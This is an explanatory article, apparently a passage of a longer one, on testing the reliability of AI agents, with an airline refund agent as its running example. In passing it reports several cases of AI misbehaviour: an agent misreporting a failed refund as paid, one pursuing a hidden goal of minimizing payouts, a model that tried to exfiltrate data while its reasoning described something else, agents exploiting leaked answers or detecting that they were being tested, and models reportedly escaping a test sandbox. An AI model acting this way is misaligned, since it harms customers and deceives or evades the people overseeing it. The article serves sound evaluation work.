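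In effect, the old formula gave the share of tasks on which all the runs agreed. Removing the *K*/(*K* − 1) factor alone would not have helped, because every mixed task would then have scored 0. So the correction also divides by 0.25, the largest possible variance. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the researchers publish their scores, Ben Crestel, Davi Valério, Jonathan Almeida and Adriana Prado independently reported the mistake.

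They could find it because the researchers had published the formula. If evaluators also publish the number of successes on each task, anyone can recalculate the scores after a correction without paying for new runs.

Even with the corrected formula, the score depends on the number of runs. The second refund agent has a true outcome consistency of 0.36, but it would score 0.49 on average with five runs per task and 0.39 with twenty, because a few runs often agree by chance. The supervisor and the outside auditor therefore need the same number of runs. They also need the same rule for ties. The paper describes its discrimination metric as equivalent to a standard one, but the printed formula gives ties no credit, which would lower the refund agent's score from 0.62 to 0.38.

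### Results for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest from each company were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The models worked as agents on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The researchers used only 26 airline tasks from τ-bench because 24 others contained errors.

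Agents attempted each task five times, with temperature set to 0 wherever the model allowed it. For the robustness tests, GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task in the style of real users, with typos and abbreviations. The test software also injected faults into 20% of calls and, in a separate test, changed details such as field names and time formats. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

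Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than earlier models but no more reliable on GAIA.

The tracker gives accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability scores from 0.69 to 0.87. The reliability scores fall in a narrow range partly because robustness makes up a third of each score and is at least 0.84 for every agent, which leaves little room for improvement. The six most accurate agents are also the six most reliable. The results are good evidence that reliability has grown more slowly than accuracy, but they don't show that the two are unrelated.

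The robustness scores may also be high because the test was easy. In the published pseudocode, the software that injects a fault retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. At those rates, only about a tenth of the injected faults, or 2% of all calls, would reach the agent. Rewording the instructions was a harder test, and some models lost much more accuracy than others.

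Outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. The least accurate agent scored 0.80, higher than an agent with 71.1% accuracy, which again shows why consistency should be reported alongside accuracy. Agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to solve a task. Calibration improved in recent models, while discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA.

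Newer models broke fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is also the refund agent's most obvious risk. The airline can't adopt these scores as they are, because the researchers used only one scaffold per benchmark and relied on an AI judge to assess safety.

Calibration in particular depends on the setting. On τ-bench, all the agents were severely overconfident. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite for OpenAI's coding agent when it reproduced the results of scientific papers. Five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of 32.1%. None of them seemed better than chance at telling which tasks it had got right. The airline would have to measure confidence on its own refund requests before using it to decide which cases a person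 should check.

### Consistency in the newest models

Neither set of results covers a model released after May 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer models, but only on answering questions without tools. Its benchmark contains 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that require the same skill. Each model answered every question six times.

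The strictest measure, family pass^4, is the probability that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each. The estimate for each question is C(*c*, 4)/C(6, 4), where *c* is the number of correct answers in six tries, and the family's score is the product of its four estimates. The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on single tries but averaged 86% on this measure.

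| Model and reasoning effort | Single tries correct | Same question correct four times | All 16 answers in a family correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, highest | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low | 94.9% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, highest | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, highest | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

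Some decline is inevitable when a single error in 16 answers counts as failure. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread randomly, its score would fall to 0.978¹⁶, or 70%. It scored 92.4% instead because it mostly fails the same questions each time, like the first refund agent. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

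Testing different versions of a request matters as well as repeating the same one. Among the top 12 models, most families with any error had errors on just one of the four questions. A test with only one version of each refund request could easily miss the wording that causes errors.

The table also shows how much a settings change can affect consistency. Lowering GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning effort reduced its score by 3 points on single tries but by 18 points on whole families. Anthropic made a similar change in March when it lowered Claude Code's default effort, and a test of average success might barely have detected it.

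These percentages don't predict how often an agent will fail at its job. The researchers chose questions that earlier models had got wrong at least once, and 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading images. An agent may also catch a mistake by checking a tool's output, or carry a small mistake through several steps.

### Objections to measuring reliability separately

Two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the two refund agents do, so reliability needs separate tests. These tests might become unnecessary if models become capable enough, since an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but argue that current agents are far from it.

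The evidence suggests that more capable agents tend to be more consistent, but not always. In Nadgir and colleagues' small sample, the most accurate agent was also the most consistent. Kelly and colleagues found that a company's larger models were generally more consistent, but Gemini 4 Neon scored 85.8% and the flagship Gemini 4 Carbon 80.5%. An airline deciding on a particular update therefore cannot rely on the general tendency.

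Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be of little use, and an agent that can take different routes to a solution may cope better with obstacles. Rabanser and colleagues reply that evaluators can reweight or drop any metric that doesn't suit the job.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes stability from consistency. A model is stable if irrelevant details, such as the order of the options, don't affect its choices. It is consistent if its choices also stay the same across different contexts, which may be undesirable. For example, the refund agent should give the same answer however a customer phrases a request, but a different one if the ticket has different fare rules.

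Their experiments asked models to choose between a guaranteed payoff and a gamble. Models from 2026 tended to be more stable and consistent than older ones because they more often picked the option with the higher expected value. Many of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were also surprisingly insensitive to the details of a scenario, such as legal constraints. An agent that ignored legal constraints in every refund case would score well on consistency even though its decisions were bad.

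Rabanser and colleagues also note that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals that its user doesn't share. If the refund agent had learned to minimize payouts, it could reject valid claims from customers who don't mention the relevant rule, and do so every time, however they phrased the claim. They argue that reliability is necessary for deployment but not sufficient, and that companies still need human oversight and monitoring. They also warn that developers could improve the scores without fixing the underlying faults.

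### Testing whether an agent reports honestly

Oversight often depends on what the agent tells people about its own work. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers make honest reporting a requirement and test it like any other. It defines an honesty bug as an explicit claim that conflicts with the agent's own judgment at the time, in a situation that requires faithful reporting. The definition excludes omissions and implied claims.

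Honesty in this sense differs from accuracy. Suppose the refund tool returns an error and the agent tells the customer the money is on its way. The tool's log proves the statement is false. If the agent wrote in its reasoning just before the message that the refund had failed, the test has found an honesty bug. If the agent misread the error as a success, it made an honest mistake, and a clearer error message might fix it. If the reasoning is unavailable, the verdict on honesty is "inconclusive".

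An airline that rents a closed model may get many inconclusive verdicts, because Xiao and colleagues accept only the model's original reasoning as direct evidence, and some providers supply only a summary or nothing at all. Evaluators can ask the agent follow-up questions instead, but its later answers may reflect a changed judgment. The original reasoning can also mislead. Xiao and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Cohere in which Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to upload data externally, although its reasoning described replying without tools.

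The proposal is a research plan with no experimental results yet. It calls for retesting after every change to the model or scaffold, and part of it is practical now. The airline can compare the agent's messages with the tool logs and count the false statements in each version, even when it can't tell whether they were dishonest.

### Defining trustworthiness over realistic cases

In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition doesn't yet apply to AI agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure or what range of demands an agent will face. They avoid the word "trustworthiness", which in AI research often also covers fairness, transparency, accountability and privacy.

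Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, do define it. They describe an agent's trustworthiness as a profile of five properties: reliability, robustness, safety, social and ethical alignment, and operational integrity, which includes staying within budget and recovering from tool failures. The profile belongs to the whole deployed system, including its instructions and tools, and not to the model alone. They estimate it as a weighted average over test scenarios:

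T = (1/*Z*) Σ *w*(*s*) × *m*(*s*)

Here *m*(*s*) is the set of five scores in scenario *s*, *w*(*s*) is the scenario's weight, and *Z* is the sum of the weights. If the weights match how often each scenario occurs in use, the result estimates average performance in use.

The choice of weights can change how good an update looks. In the hypothetical airline comparison, with nine cancelled flights for every partly used ticket, the new version scored less than 2 percentage points higher than the old one. With equal numbers of each, the improvement would be 16.5 points, from 79.5% to 96.0%.

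Qi and colleagues used their method to find and fix weaknesses in one agent. The agent's violation rate fell from 16.7% to 4.2%, but with only 24 scenarios, that is a drop from four violations to one. The fixes also helped 13 other systems on a set of 100 scenarios. The fixes therefore carried over between models, but these results don't establish that the scenarios matched real use.

The airline has a better starting point than a company testing a general assistant, because its records show what customers ask for. Weighting scenarios by past frequency would still give almost no weight to a rare fraud that could cost more than a year of small errors. Qi and colleagues allow extra weight for such scenarios, but the result then measures risk rather than average performance. The airline should publish the weights with the scores so that an auditor can recalculate the result with different weights.

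## Building tests that give the same answer when repeated

An evaluator who tests an unchanged agent twice should get nearly the same score. Extra runs average out the agent's own variation, but they can't correct faults in the test, such as a wrong answer key or test bookings that an earlier run altered. The evaluator has to design the test so that its tasks, environment and grading stay the same unless someone changes them on purpose.

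### Choosing the tasks

The supervisor's test of the refund agent has 200 requests. Drawing them at random from a recent quarter keeps the airline from picking memorable cases, but would yield about 162 cancelled flights and only 4 cases that should go to a person. It is better to sample the rare types more heavily and correct for this in the score.

| Type of request (invented figures) | Share of real requests | Tasks in the test | Correct |
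|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled flight | 81% | 80 | 78 |
| Partly used ticket | 9% | 50 | 45 |
| No refund due | 8% | 40 | 34 |
| Case for a person, such as a claim above €400 | 2% | 30 | 27 |
| All | 100% | 200 | 184 |

The agent gets 92% of the test tasks right. Weighting each task type by its share of real requests gives 0.81 × 97.5% + 0.09 × 90% + 0.08 × 85% + 0.02 × 90%, or 95.7%.

The last two types matter because an agent that paid every claim would get a perfect score on a test with only valid claims. The airline therefore has to sample from all requests, including those that ended without a payment. It also can't use the old agent's decisions as the answer key, since some were wrong. Two employees should separately work out each answer from the fare rules, without seeing what the agent did.

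The airline can reuse parts of existing evaluations. Ghosh (2026), in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, recommends starting from existing tasks, environments and tools so that evaluators can focus on domain expertise and validation. For instance, *τ-bench* already has a simulated airline. However, *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a set of recommendations on benchmark design, calls for evaluators to acknowledge the limitations of reused data. The refund agent's evaluators could keep the simulation software and replace the bookings and fare rules with their own.

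### Resetting the environment

Before every run, the test harness for an airline refund agent should restore the bookings and the agent's memory to their starting state. Otherwise, if the agent refunds a ticket in the first run, it will find the ticket already refunded in the second, and the grader will mark it wrong for correctly refusing to pay again. The harness should also give the agent the same date in every run. If the agent saw the real date, a claim made 20 days after a flight, within a 30-day limit, would appear too late when the test was repeated a month later. If a language model plays the customer, the evaluator also has to keep that model's version and instructions the same.

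Software engineers often package an environment as a container image, a file that holds the programs and data a test needs. A checksum identifies the exact image. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) found that none of the eight papers on agent benchmarks fully disclosed such an image. Their average disclosure score was 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for four older benchmarks without agents. Ghaderi scored the papers alone in a single pass, so the exact figures are tentative.

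### Grading the result and the path

The grader should check what happened to the booking and the payment, regardless of what the agent told the customer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) cites 1,750 runs of four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in all its runs but solved the task in only 44% of them.

Checking only the final state is not enough. In 40 tasks, a fifth of the test, no refund is due and the correct outcome is an unchanged booking. An agent that crashed before replying would pass all of them unless the grader also checked that the customer received a refusal with the right reason.

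An agent can also reach the correct final state after taking improper steps. It may have opened another passenger's booking, or tried to pay €600 and been stopped only by the permission limit. In Princeton's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Rabanser and colleagues explain that their AI judge must quote evidence from the transcript for each broken rule. The airline's rules should name required steps, such as confirming the customer's identity before paying, and forbidden ones. Requiring one exact sequence would penalize agents that reach the right refund by another sensible route.

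### Replaying recorded requests

Before a release, the airline can also replay last month's conversations through the new version. The harness supplies each conversation up to the point where the old version acted, and the new version chooses the next step. A stand-in for the refund tool records the payment without making it. The airline should replace each name and booking number with the same substitute throughout a case, or the agent's identity checks will fail.

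Replaying customers' requests covers many more cases than a hand-made test and keeps their original wording. If the two versions make the same decision on 1,940 of 2,000 requests (invented figures), employees can begin with the 60 on which they disagree. They should also read a sample of the others, because both versions may have made the same mistake.

A recording becomes less useful once the new version departs from it. If the old version asked for a doctor's letter and the new one asks for a receipt, the customer's recorded reply doesn't fit the new question. The recording also has no booking system response for lookups the old version never made. The harness can stop there and grade that single step, or it can restore a copy of the bookings and let a simulated customer continue, but the rest of the run is no longer a replay of real traffic.

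A good recording of an agent's run contains more than the conversation. Jarmak gives an example of a run in which an agent's action took effect but the system never saved the result. If that action were an airline refund, the conversation alone might not show whether the airline had paid it. The recording needs separate entries for the payment request, the payment and the saved confirmation.

### Errors in the answer key

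Nearly half of the airline tasks in *τ-bench*, an established benchmark, are faulty (24 of 50). Princeton researchers found that such errors distort calibration in particular, because an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Suppose the refund agent is 95% confident in each of 100 decisions and gets 95 right, but the key marks ten of those as wrong. Its measured accuracy falls to 85%, so it appears 10 points overconfident even though it is perfectly calibrated. When the researchers removed the faulty tasks, predictability and safety scores rose for almost all agents.

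A wrong answer key can also make an improvement look like a fault. If the key lists €120 for a refund that should be €140, an old version that makes the same mistake passes, and a new version that pays the correct amount counts as a negative flip.

Evaluators can start by rereading the tasks that every version fails. They can also use AI for a first check. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), an AI auditor receives the reference answer along with any reference solution and test scripts. It is instructed to look for other valid answers and for tests that are too narrow or don't match the task, and to confirm claims by reading the files. A person should still decide whether to change the answer key, since the auditor may misunderstand a task in the same way as the agent.

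Agents sometimes fail tasks because of errors in the test harness. While looking for leaks in their GAIA scaffold, researchers at Princeton University found that agents had failed every task with an Excel file because a software import was missing. They had also given agents a function to read restricted files but none to write them. When agents fail every task of one kind, that is a reason to check the harness before attributing the failures to the agents.

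### Answers within the agent's reach

The same audit found three ways an agent could reach GAIA's answers. Each task's input file contained both the question and the correct answer. The harness passed only the question to the agent, but the agent could open the folder that held the file. File paths also included the benchmark's name, so the agent could tell that it was being tested and might behave differently. Finally, agents often went straight to websites with copies of the answers. The researchers removed the answers from the files, took the name out of the paths and blocked the common online copies.

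Leaks are especially misleading after an update if the new version is better at exploiting them. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, reran SWE-bench Multilingual, a benchmark of repairs to public software, in a stricter harness that hid each project's later history and blocked most network access. The scores differed from those in the standard harness by less than 1 point for Claude Opus 4.6, but by 9.1 points for Opus 4.8 Max. If leaks account for those differences, the standard harness inflated the newer model's advantage by more than 8 points. Part of the effect could instead come from blocking legitimate uses of the network. Cursor prefers its own benchmark, which is based on private code, partly because agents can use their normal tools there.

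The refund test can also give away the answer if the booking records show what happened after the original decision, such as a note saying "€140 refunded on 3 May". The harness therefore has to restore each booking to its state before that decision. Test bookings shouldn't have names like "REFUSE-14" either.

Network restrictions also protect people outside the test. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

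### Differences in computing resources

Two evaluators can use the same tasks and answer key but get different scores because one gives the agent more memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a 2026 experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The company kept the Claude model, harness and tasks the same and tried six levels of computing resources. Removing all limits raised the score by 6 percentage points compared with strictly enforcing the benchmark's recommended amounts.

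The extra resources reduced infrastructure errors, but beyond three times the original allowance they also made the test easier. Under strict enforcement, the system shut down any task that exceeded its allowance even for a moment, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Tripling the allowance reduced these errors to 2.1%, but the score did not change significantly, because most of the interrupted runs would have failed anyway. Removing the limit reduced errors by another 1.6 percentage points but raised the success rate by almost 4, because agents could now use methods that had previously run out of memory, such as installing large software packages.

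The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where scores rose by 1.54 points when Anthropic increased memory fivefold across 227 problems, with ten runs of each. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks set a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher cut-off, close enough together that the score is statistically the same at both. It also advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless evaluators have documented and matched their setups.

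Terminal-Bench used this method to recalibrate version 4.0, which allows eight hours for every task. The refund agent uses little memory, so its scores probably depend more on response times. If booking lookups time out during busy hours, the same test could give a lower score on Monday morning than on Sunday night. The harness should count timeouts separately from wrong decisions. Evaluators should also write down before the test which failures they will rerun, because rerunning only those that look unlucky will inflate the score.

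### When the grader changes

Ordinary code can check a refund amount, but an AI grader is often needed to judge whether a refusal gave the right reason, and that grader may change too. Suppose the old version of the agent scores 184 out of 200 in June, and the new version scores 180 in September with an updated grader. The airline then regrades the June transcripts with the September grader and gets 176. By the same standard, the new version scored four tasks higher, and the apparent decline came from a stricter grader.

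The airline can prevent most of this by fixing the grader's model, settings and instructions and recording them along with the agent's configuration. But the grading model's maker may retire it. The airline should therefore save full transcripts and final booking states, so it can run the old and new graders on the same evidence before the old one is retired. Regrading works even if the old agent no longer exists.

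Regrading puts the scores on one scale, but it doesn't show which grader is right. For that, the airline needs a sample that people have labelled. Simple agreement with the labels can be misleading when most decisions are correct. Jarmak gives an example with 100 decisions, in which two graders both pass 85 and both fail 5, and each fails 5 that the other passes. They agree on 90%. But each passes 90% of the decisions, so they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, by chance. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

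κ = (observed − expected)/(1 − expected) = (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two graders that passed everything would agree on 100% of decisions while missing every error.

The sample also needs enough defective decisions. If 2% of decisions are defective, a random sample of 100 contains about two, and each one the grader misses lowers its measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. With 40 defective decisions, each miss lowers the rate by 2.5 points. The airline would have to search about 2,000 decisions to find that many, and then reweight the results to estimate the grader's accuracy in normal use.

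An unchanged grader also keeps its faults. If people find that it often accepts wrong reasons for refusals, the airline should replace it and regrade the old transcripts.

### Fixed and renewed tests

Reusing the same tasks makes results directly comparable, but the test becomes less informative over time. Answers may leak, and engineers may reword the agent's instructions until it passes those particular tasks. The test may also saturate, meaning nearly every version passes and the score can't show further improvement.

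Terminal-Bench 4.0 removed eight tasks, including two with public solutions and two that all the latest models had solved five times out of five. Removing easy tasks makes sense for a benchmark that ranks models, but the airline should keep some easy tasks in its own tests because a new version of its agent that fails a routine cancellation has a serious fault.

The benchmark's version numbers tell evaluators what to do with their old results.

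| Part of the number that changes | Reason for the change | Old results | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (3.0 to 4.0) | New tasks, prompts, tools or resources | Rerun | A new fare rule |
| Second (4.0 to 4.1) | A change to the grading | Regrade | A corrected refund amount in the key |
| Third (4.1.0 to 4.1.1) | A change to documentation or other details | Reuse | A clearer description of a task |

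If the old version is gone, it may be impossible to rerun it, but tasks shared by both tests can still be used to compare the versions. Suppose the old version passed 92% of the June test. The airline reuses 100 of those tasks in September, 90 of which the old version had passed, and adds 100 new ones. The new version passes 96 of the reused tasks and 80 of the new ones, or 88% overall. The agent seems to have declined, even though the new version did better on the tasks both versions attempted.

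To estimate how the old version would have done on the new tasks, the airline can compare odds, the number of successes for each failure. On the shared tasks, the odds were 90/10 = 9 for the old version and 96/4 = 24 for the new one, which is 2.67 times as high. The new version's odds on the new tasks were 80/20 = 4. If the same ratio applies there, the old version's odds would have been 4/2.67 = 1.5, a success rate of 60%. The old version's estimated score on the whole September test is 75%, compared with 88% for the new version.

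This estimate is sensitive to small changes in the results. If the new version had got 94 of the shared tasks right instead of 96, the old version's estimated success rate on the new tasks would be 70%. The method also assumes that the new version's advantage is the same on both sets of tasks, which is false if the shared tasks have leaked or the new ones involve a different skill. The airline can reduce the risk of leaks by hiding some shared tasks from the engineers who adjust the agent. The NIST programme described by PYMNTS similarly tests models on data they have not seen, beginning with models that process images and text.

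Fixed and renewed tests also measure different things. In its report AI 800-3, NIST distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent. It applies generalized linear mixed models, a more elaborate method related to the odds calculation, to 22 language models on three benchmarks. This method often gives more precise estimates of uncertainty than current ones. For a release decision, the airline needs to know how accurate its agent will be on future requests as well as on the 200 in its test.

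### What NIST asks evaluators to document

NIST released draft guidance AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on 30 January 2026 and sought comments until March 2026. NIST still lists it as an initial public draft. The guidance is voluntary and also applies to AI agents. Its practices cover defining the objective and choosing a benchmark, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The airline's report might include these entries.

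| What the draft covers | Entry for the refund agent (invented) |
|---|---|
| Objective | Decide refund requests up to €400 under the fare rules of 1 September |
| Choice of benchmark | 200 tasks sampled from one quarter's requests |
| Protocol settings | Full configuration record; one run per task |
| Debugging | Two employees checked every answer and corrected three |
| Uncertainty | A margin of error for the total score; variation between runs not estimated separately |
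| Results | Total score, the result of each task, and transcripts |
| Qualified claim | 95.7% correct on requests like those in the sampled quarter |

The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, which Singapore's AI safety institute published in July 2026, does not cover agent evaluations. It refers readers to the draft AI 800-2 and other sources for matters such as scaffold design and isolated test environments.

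In their comment on the draft, the Princeton researchers support its structure but ask for stricter requirements. The draft treats the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but the researchers want repeated runs to be a basic part of the protocol. They would also make releasing transcripts a precondition for evaluating an agent's safety, while the draft describes it as an emerging practice. Under their proposal, the airline's one run per task could be used to estimate accuracy, but not to show that the agent would make the same decision again.

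## Comparing the new version with the old one

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version got 97.6% right and the June version 2.4%. Many people that summer took the study as proof that an update had made GPT-4 much worse. Over the same months, GPT-3.5, an older model, improved from 7.4% to 86.8%.

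All 500 numbers were prime, so the correct answer was always yes. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested the same models on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "composite". On a test with only primes, this change in the default answer looked like a loss of ability. Kapoor suggested in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that further training on fewer primes and more composites might have caused the change.

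Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their own test.

| Version | Correct on 500 primes | Correct on 500 primes and 500 composites |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 97.6% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 2.4% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 7.4% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 86.8% | 76.2% |

GPT-4's score still fell by 33 points, which seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, but the two teams used different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000. If the March version still got 97.6% of the primes right, it must have got about 70% of these composites right. A model could do nearly as well by checking only the last digit, because about 67% of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded numbers with any factor below 30 to prevent such shortcuts, and all the versions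 did equally badly on their numbers.

An airline could make the same mistake with its refund agent. If the test contains only valid claims, an update that makes the agent more reluctant to pay would look like a large drop in accuracy. Evaluators should therefore compare how often each version gives each answer, as well as how often it is right. In the revised study, the June version of GPT-4 called about 99% of the numbers composite, a clear sign that its default answer had changed.

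A change in how a model formats its answers can still cause serious problems. In another of Chen and colleagues' tests, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had begun to put quotation marks and a label around its code. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the test did not measure whether the code was correct, but they agree that such changes can break products built on a model.

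An instruction can also stop working after an update. Asking the March version to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the mixed set of numbers from 59.6% to 84.0%. The June version did not follow the instruction and scored 51% with or without it. If the refund agent does worse after an update, the airline should check whether revised instructions fix the problem before concluding that the new model is less capable.

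### Counting what an update breaks

Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4 467 visual puzzles. The June version scored about 2 points higher than the March version overall, yet it failed some puzzles that the March version had solved. Each of these is a negative flip, a task that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. The negative flip rate is

negative flip rate = (negative flips) / (tasks the old version got right)

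It equals 1 minus the compatibility score that Bansal and colleagues used for human-AI teams.

Suppose the airline runs both versions once on a harder test of 200 refund requests (all figures invented).

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 132 | 18 | 150 |
| Old version wrong | 24 | 26 | 50 |
| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

The success rate rises from 75% to 78%, while the negative flip rate is 18/150, or 12%. Dividing by all 200 tasks would give 9%, so a report should include the denominator. The two success rates alone would not reveal the flips, because an update with no negative flips and 6 positive ones would also raise the number of successful tasks from 150 to 156.

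### Testing whether the difference is due to chance

Because both versions attempted the same tasks, the airline can use a paired test. McNemar's exact test ignores the 158 tasks on which the versions agree and looks only at the 42 flips. If the update made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a fair coin. The *p*-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 24:

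*p* = 2 × [C(42, 0) + C(42, 1) + … + C(42, 18)] / 2⁴² ≈ 0.44

A split this uneven would occur by chance 44% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of any overall change. A smaller test can give stronger evidence if the flips are more one-sided. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) compares two methods on only 20 tasks. One method succeeds on 8 tasks where the other fails, and the reverse happens on 1 task, which gives a *p*-value of 0.04.

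The airline also needs to know how large the change could be. With *b* negative flips, *c* positive flips and *n* tasks, the change in the success rate is (*c* − *b*)/*n*, and its standard error is

SE = √(*b* + *c* − (*c* − *b*)²/*n*) / *n*

For the refund agent, the change is +3 points, with a standard error of 3.2. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about −3 to +9 points. If the airline had tested the versions on two separate sets of 200 requests and gotten the same scores, the interval would run from about −5 to +11. Pairing makes the estimate more precise because a hard request is usually hard for both versions.

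### Showing that an update is no worse

A *p*-value of 0.44 does not show that the new version is as good as the old one, because with few enough tasks even a harmful update would usually produce no significant difference. A non-inferiority test instead requires evidence that the new version is not unacceptably worse. The evaluator chooses a margin, the largest acceptable decline, and accepts the update only if the confidence interval for the change in performance excludes declines of that size or larger.

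The lower end of the refund agent's interval is −3.3 points, so the result supports the claim that the new version is at most 5 points worse, but not that it is at most 2 points worse. The airline has to set the margin before it sees the results. Otherwise, someone could choose 5 points just because the update would pass.

A stricter margin requires more tasks. If the two versions are equally good and 21% of tasks flip, as they did here, the airline would need about 660 tasks to have an 80% chance of showing that the new version is no more than 5 points worse. For a margin of 2 points, it would need about 4,100. With only 200 tasks, an equally good version would pass the 5-point test about a third of the time.

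### When improvements hide failures

The overall test can miss large changes that cancel each other out. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of bias in medical AI agents, found in simulations that the exact test could barely detect an effect that changed direction from case to case. Counting all the flips doesn't solve this, because the total doesn't show their direction.

The airline can look for such changes by testing each type of request separately. Suppose the 42 flips are distributed like this.

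| Type of request (invented figures) | Tasks | Old version right | New version right | Negative flips | Positive flips | Exact *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled flight | 80 | 76 | 64 | 14 | 2 | 0.004 |
| Partly used ticket | 50 | 20 | 38 | 4 | 22 | 0.0005 |
| No refund due | 40 | 34 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Case for a person | 30 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 200 | 150 | 156 | 18 | 24 | 0.44 |

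The new version is much better on partly used tickets and much worse on cancelled flights. Partly used tickets make up a far larger share of the test than of real traffic, so the total score makes the new version look better than it would be in practice. If cancelled flights make up 81% of real requests and partly used tickets 9%, the new version would score about 9 points lower than the old one on real requests, although it scored 3 points higher on the test. An airline that applied a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin only to the unweighted total would have accepted this update.

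Testing four types separately gives four chances of a false alarm. Holm's correction allows for this by comparing the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. Both changes in the table remain significant after this correction. *RAGFlip* (2026) applies the same correction to negative flips after developers replace the retriever, the component that finds documents for a model. The airline could use these tests when it keeps the same model but changes the tool that looks up fare rules.

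### Flips that happen without an update

Some flips are due to chance rather than the update. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of success on a task under both versions. If the airline runs each version once, there is a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) that the old one succeeds and the new one fails. Across 40 such tasks, an update that changed nothing would produce about 10 negative flips and 10 positive ones.

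The exact test allows for this noise. As *Instability Floors* explains, if the chance of success on each task is unchanged, flips in the two directions are equally likely, so one run per task is enough for a valid test. The negative flip rate does not allow for it, but the airline can estimate how much of the rate is noise by running the old version twice. If 12 tasks go from right to wrong between the two runs, only about 6 of the update's 18 negative flips are beyond what noise would produce.

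To find out which flips are real, the airline can run each of the 18 tasks five more times with each version. It should leave out the original runs because it used them to choose the tasks. If the old version succeeds all five times and the new version fails all five, the update almost certainly broke the task. If the update hadn't changed the task's success rate, the chance of this result would be at most 1 in 1,024, whatever that rate was.

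*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* used 60,000 runs of coding agents to measure how much their scores vary by chance. The study combined three open-weight models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to public software. An agent's single-pass score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which of the ten passes was used. An update that appears to add 2 or 3 points in a single pass may therefore not have improved the agent.

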